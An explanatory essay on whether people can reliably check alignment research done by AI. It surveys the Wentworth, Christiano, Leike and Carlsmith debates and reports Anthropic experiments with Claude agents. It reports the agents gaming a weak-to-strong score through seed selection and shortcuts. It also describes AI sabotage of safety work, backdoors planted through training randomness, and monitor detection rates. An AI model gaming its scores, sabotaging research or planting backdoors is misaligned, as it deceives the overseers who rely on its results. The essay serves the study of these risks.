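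A commenter on Wentworth's post reported usually discovering clever features in popular products rather than hidden flaws. The commenter added that a product can be worth buying even if a long investigation would find ways to improve it. A noisy fridge can still keep food cold, for example, but the argument applies to alignment research only if the undiscovered flaws are similarly tolerable.

Wentworth makes a similar point about peer review, which he thinks is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. If they faced a death sentence for missing one, he says, almost nobody would feel competent to review a paper. Christiano replies that if authors faced the same penalty for making an error, nobody would be competent to write a paper. He thinks a meaningful chance of catching each problem is enough for delegation, but whether it is enough depends on how much harm a missed problem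 does.

### Research written to please the reviewer

Leike's earlier post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, drew a long exchange about the second premise. Wentworth objected that rewarding proposals for looking promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. He argued that evaluation is no easier than generation under those incentives. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

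Christiano replied that the size of the problem depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, recognising good work is far easier than producing it, even without a formal statement to check. In fields that rest on complicated judgements, it is only slightly easier. He placed alignment somewhere in the middle, with large variation between its branches. Wentworth thought good work is easy to recognise in the first group because those fields have precise definitions of the things they study, which alignment does not yet have. Christiano answered that a good definition is easier to recognise than to invent.

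In cryptography, whether checking is easier than inventing depends on whether one counts the work of learning how to check. Another commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used cipher, took perhaps a tenth of the effort spent learning which attacks a cipher must resist. Even now, nobody can prove that AES is secure. Christiano maintained that recognising a good cipher is still clearly easier than inventing one. Checking one more cipher may take little effort, but only after decades of work on how to check, and alignment is a much younger field.

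Wentworth also argued that, among all possible ten-page documents, far fewer are both convincing and correct than are merely convincing. Another participant illustrated this with invented numbers. If 2^200 proposals are convincing and 2^100 of those are correct, a convincing proposal chosen at random has about a 1 in 10^30 chance of being correct, and selecting harder for convincingness wouldn't help.

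Christiano objected that the same argument would imply that almost all of human researchers' convincing proposals are wrong, which is not the case. Wentworth replied that human researchers can inspect and trust their own reasoning, whereas an AI system might find it easier to fake a humanlike line of reasoning than to follow one. The counting argument is weak as an estimate because neither people nor language models choose at random from all convincing documents. It is more important to know how often the system writes sound proposals and how training changes its flawed ones.

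Suppose 20 per cent of a system's proposals are sound, and reviewers accept 90 per cent of the sound ones and 10 per cent of the flawed ones. Then 69 per cent of accepted proposals are sound. If training teaches the system to write flawed proposals that reviewers accept 60 per cent of the time, that share falls to 27 per cent, even though reviewers still accept 90 per cent of the sound ones.

Leike's contribution to the exchange suggests a way to recover some of the loss. Rejecting a sound proposal wastes only the computing power needed to produce another, so reviewers can be very strict. If they accept 30 per cent of sound proposals and 1 per cent of flawed ones, 88 per cent of accepted proposals are sound, and the system has to write about 15 proposals for each one accepted. Strictness doesn't help if flawed proposals pass as often as sound ones.

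Leike thinks people working alone would probably accept some bad proposals. He defends the weaker claim that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating alignment research than at producing it. Christiano similarly thinks that fooling people is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but that good work quickly becomes easier when evaluators have plenty of time and well-informed critics. In the earlier experiments where policies misled evaluators, the evaluators had three to ten minutes.

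Christiano's confidence rests partly on contests to write innocent-looking programs that hide malicious behaviour. He found that lay people could usually recognise the trick once someone had pointed it out, and he asked for an example in which even that was hard. Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice such examples if they existed, and cited juries, who often can't tell which lawyer's criticism is right. In software, at least, a critic can show that a criticism is right by carrying out the attack.

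Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to check than to produce, people who solved the problem without AI couldn't convince anyone else that they had. One reply in the exchange is that we already rely on researchers' good faith. A colleague's proposal may contain honest mistakes, but the colleague is unlikely to have chosen it because its flaws are hard to see.

### Copied art and selective results

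An overseer can be as intelligent as an AI system and still lack information the system has. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem in 2016. Suppose a developer rewards the system for original art, but the overseer can't distinguish it from plagiarism. When the system copies a picture, it has information about the source, but the overseer might have to search every existing picture to find it.

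Christiano suggested also rewarding the system for an informative explanation of what it did. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this can fail because a good explanation sometimes lowers the overseer's rating. Suppose an original picture scores 5 points, an undetected copy scores 8, an admitted copy scores 0, and a full explanation adds 2. An unexplained copy then scores 8, more than explained original work, which scores 7, or an explained copy, which scores 2. A bonus of more than 3 points would make honest work score highest, but to set it the overseer would have to know how much undetected copying raises the score.

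An AI system doing research can also report results selectively. Suppose a method has no effect, but its measured score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. A system that runs it 20 times and reports only the best result will show a gain of almost 1.9 points on average. A reviewer can easily detect the selection if shown all 20 results, but not if shown only the best one.

### Research that experiments can test

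The philosopher Joe Carlsmith regards evaluation as a central obstacle to automating alignment research. He distinguishes kinds of research by how people can tell whether the work is good. Sometimes they only have to check whether a number went up. More often, the work resembles ordinary science, in which people design experiments, explain the results and test new predictions. Conceptual research offers no testable predictions or formal proofs, so people have to think about the argument and decide whether they believe it.

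Carlsmith expects experimental alignment research to be easier to hand over to AI than conceptual work. Researchers can rerun an AI system as often as they like and change any part of it, which biologists can't do with a brain. Conceptual work includes describing dangers that nobody can test for yet and making the overall argument that a new system is safe to use. It relies on the same kind of judgement as philosophy and political debate, which have a poor record of reaching agreement. The third premise is therefore weakest for the conceptual work needed to judge whether the experiments cover the right dangers.

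He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to study how well people judge arguments. For example, researchers could plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure how many of the mistakes reviewers find with assistance. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike describes a randomised trial that resembles Saunders and colleagues' test with planted flaws in summaries. Each evaluator sees either the original answer or a version with a planted flaw, with or without AI assistance.

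The trial can also contain a shortcut. Leike notes that an AI assistant might recognise that another model was told to spoil an answer, without understanding what is wrong with the answer. The result would then overstate how well the assistant finds natural mistakes. The trial also cannot measure how often reviewers miss a kind of flaw that no one thought to plant.

People can also judge research by the process that produced it. Most readers of a physics textbook trust it partly because they know who wrote and reviewed it. Carlsmith suggests testing how AI systems behave on problems that people can check, then studying whether that behaviour carries over to harder ones. This evidence is useful only if the systems aren't deliberately behaving better on problems they expect people to check.

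### Claude as an alignment researcher

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment on work that a number can grade. Nine copies of the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a small-scale version of people overseeing a more capable AI. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

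If the weak model is 60 per cent accurate, and the strong model reaches 80 per cent when trained on correct labels and 75 per cent when trained on the weak model's labels, the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, and reached a score of 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in five further days, at a cost of about $18,000. The "correct" labels were themselves preferences and may contain a bias towards longer answers, so a score of 1 would mean only that the strong model did as well as if it had been trained on those labels.

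*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full account of the study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how the agents tried to game the score. The agents could not access the test labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a score each time. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the ones that scored best. On mathematics questions, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak model. On code, agents ran the programs against tests, or worked out which language model had written each program and how often that model was correct. The researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions stopped the gaming only when the limit was as low as around ten across hundreds of hours of work.

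Nobody trained Claude on the score, but keeping the methods that scored highest works much like best-of-N selection. The researchers therefore tested whether the gains held in other settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they had not drawn out the model's own preferences well enough, and they tried only one method. Still, a near-perfect score on small models did not predict a clear improvement on a large one in this test.

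In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude train models to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and privacy violations. Several public benchmarks measured each failure, and Anthropic withheld others for the final test. Claude's methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also worked on the withheld benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

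On deception, Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 20 per cent for six human researchers. But Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The human researchers also had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Anthropic treats the result as support for having Claude find promising methods that people then refine.

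Another Claude model read about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4 per cent. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts, because the current model's reasoning tends to reveal them. If it caught only half, the true rate would be about 5 per cent. Planting known cases of cheating among the records, as in Leike's trial, would give a better estimate of how many attempts the monitor misses.

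### Errors that reach the next model

The fourth premise matters most when AI-produced research affects the training of a more powerful system. Anthropic tried this with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its usual alignment training. In 60 hours, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Anthropic did not test whether such gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. It also acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark to measure.

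Rare failures are hard to find by testing. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. After release, a million conversations a day would produce about ten cases a day. Developers can correct a fault that harms one user at a time, but they may be unable to correct one that lets a system disable its monitoring or copy itself elsewhere.

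Carlsmith thinks bad ideas are riskier in alignment research than in research that makes AI more capable. They might lead developers to trust a system that is working against them, while a bad idea in capability research usually leads to a failed training run, and the developers start again.

Small error rates can also add up. Suppose 2 per cent of accepted results contain a serious flaw, and a system's safety depends on 50 of them all being right. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all 50 are free of serious flaws is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. If later tests catch nine in ten flaws before anyone relies on the results, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Wentworth points out that even a visible failure may not reveal its cause. In his example, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that works only if every part does. When it fails, a worker can't tell whether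 his part caused the failure.

These figures assume that one flaw is enough to cause failure. Commenters on Wentworth's post replied that developers can build systems that tolerate errors, increase capabilities gradually and choose tasks that are easy to check. This is a good answer to honest mistakes, as long as developers wait for the results of each step. It is less reassuring if an AI system is sabotaging the research, because it could do excellent capabilities work and put hidden flaws only into safety work.

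Leike gives an example of how hard such sabotage could be to find. Someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who didn't know this would see nothing wrong with the training code. Running suspicious code to see what it does may be dangerous. In that case, he writes, rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding the flaw, so checking the work would no longer be easier than doing it.
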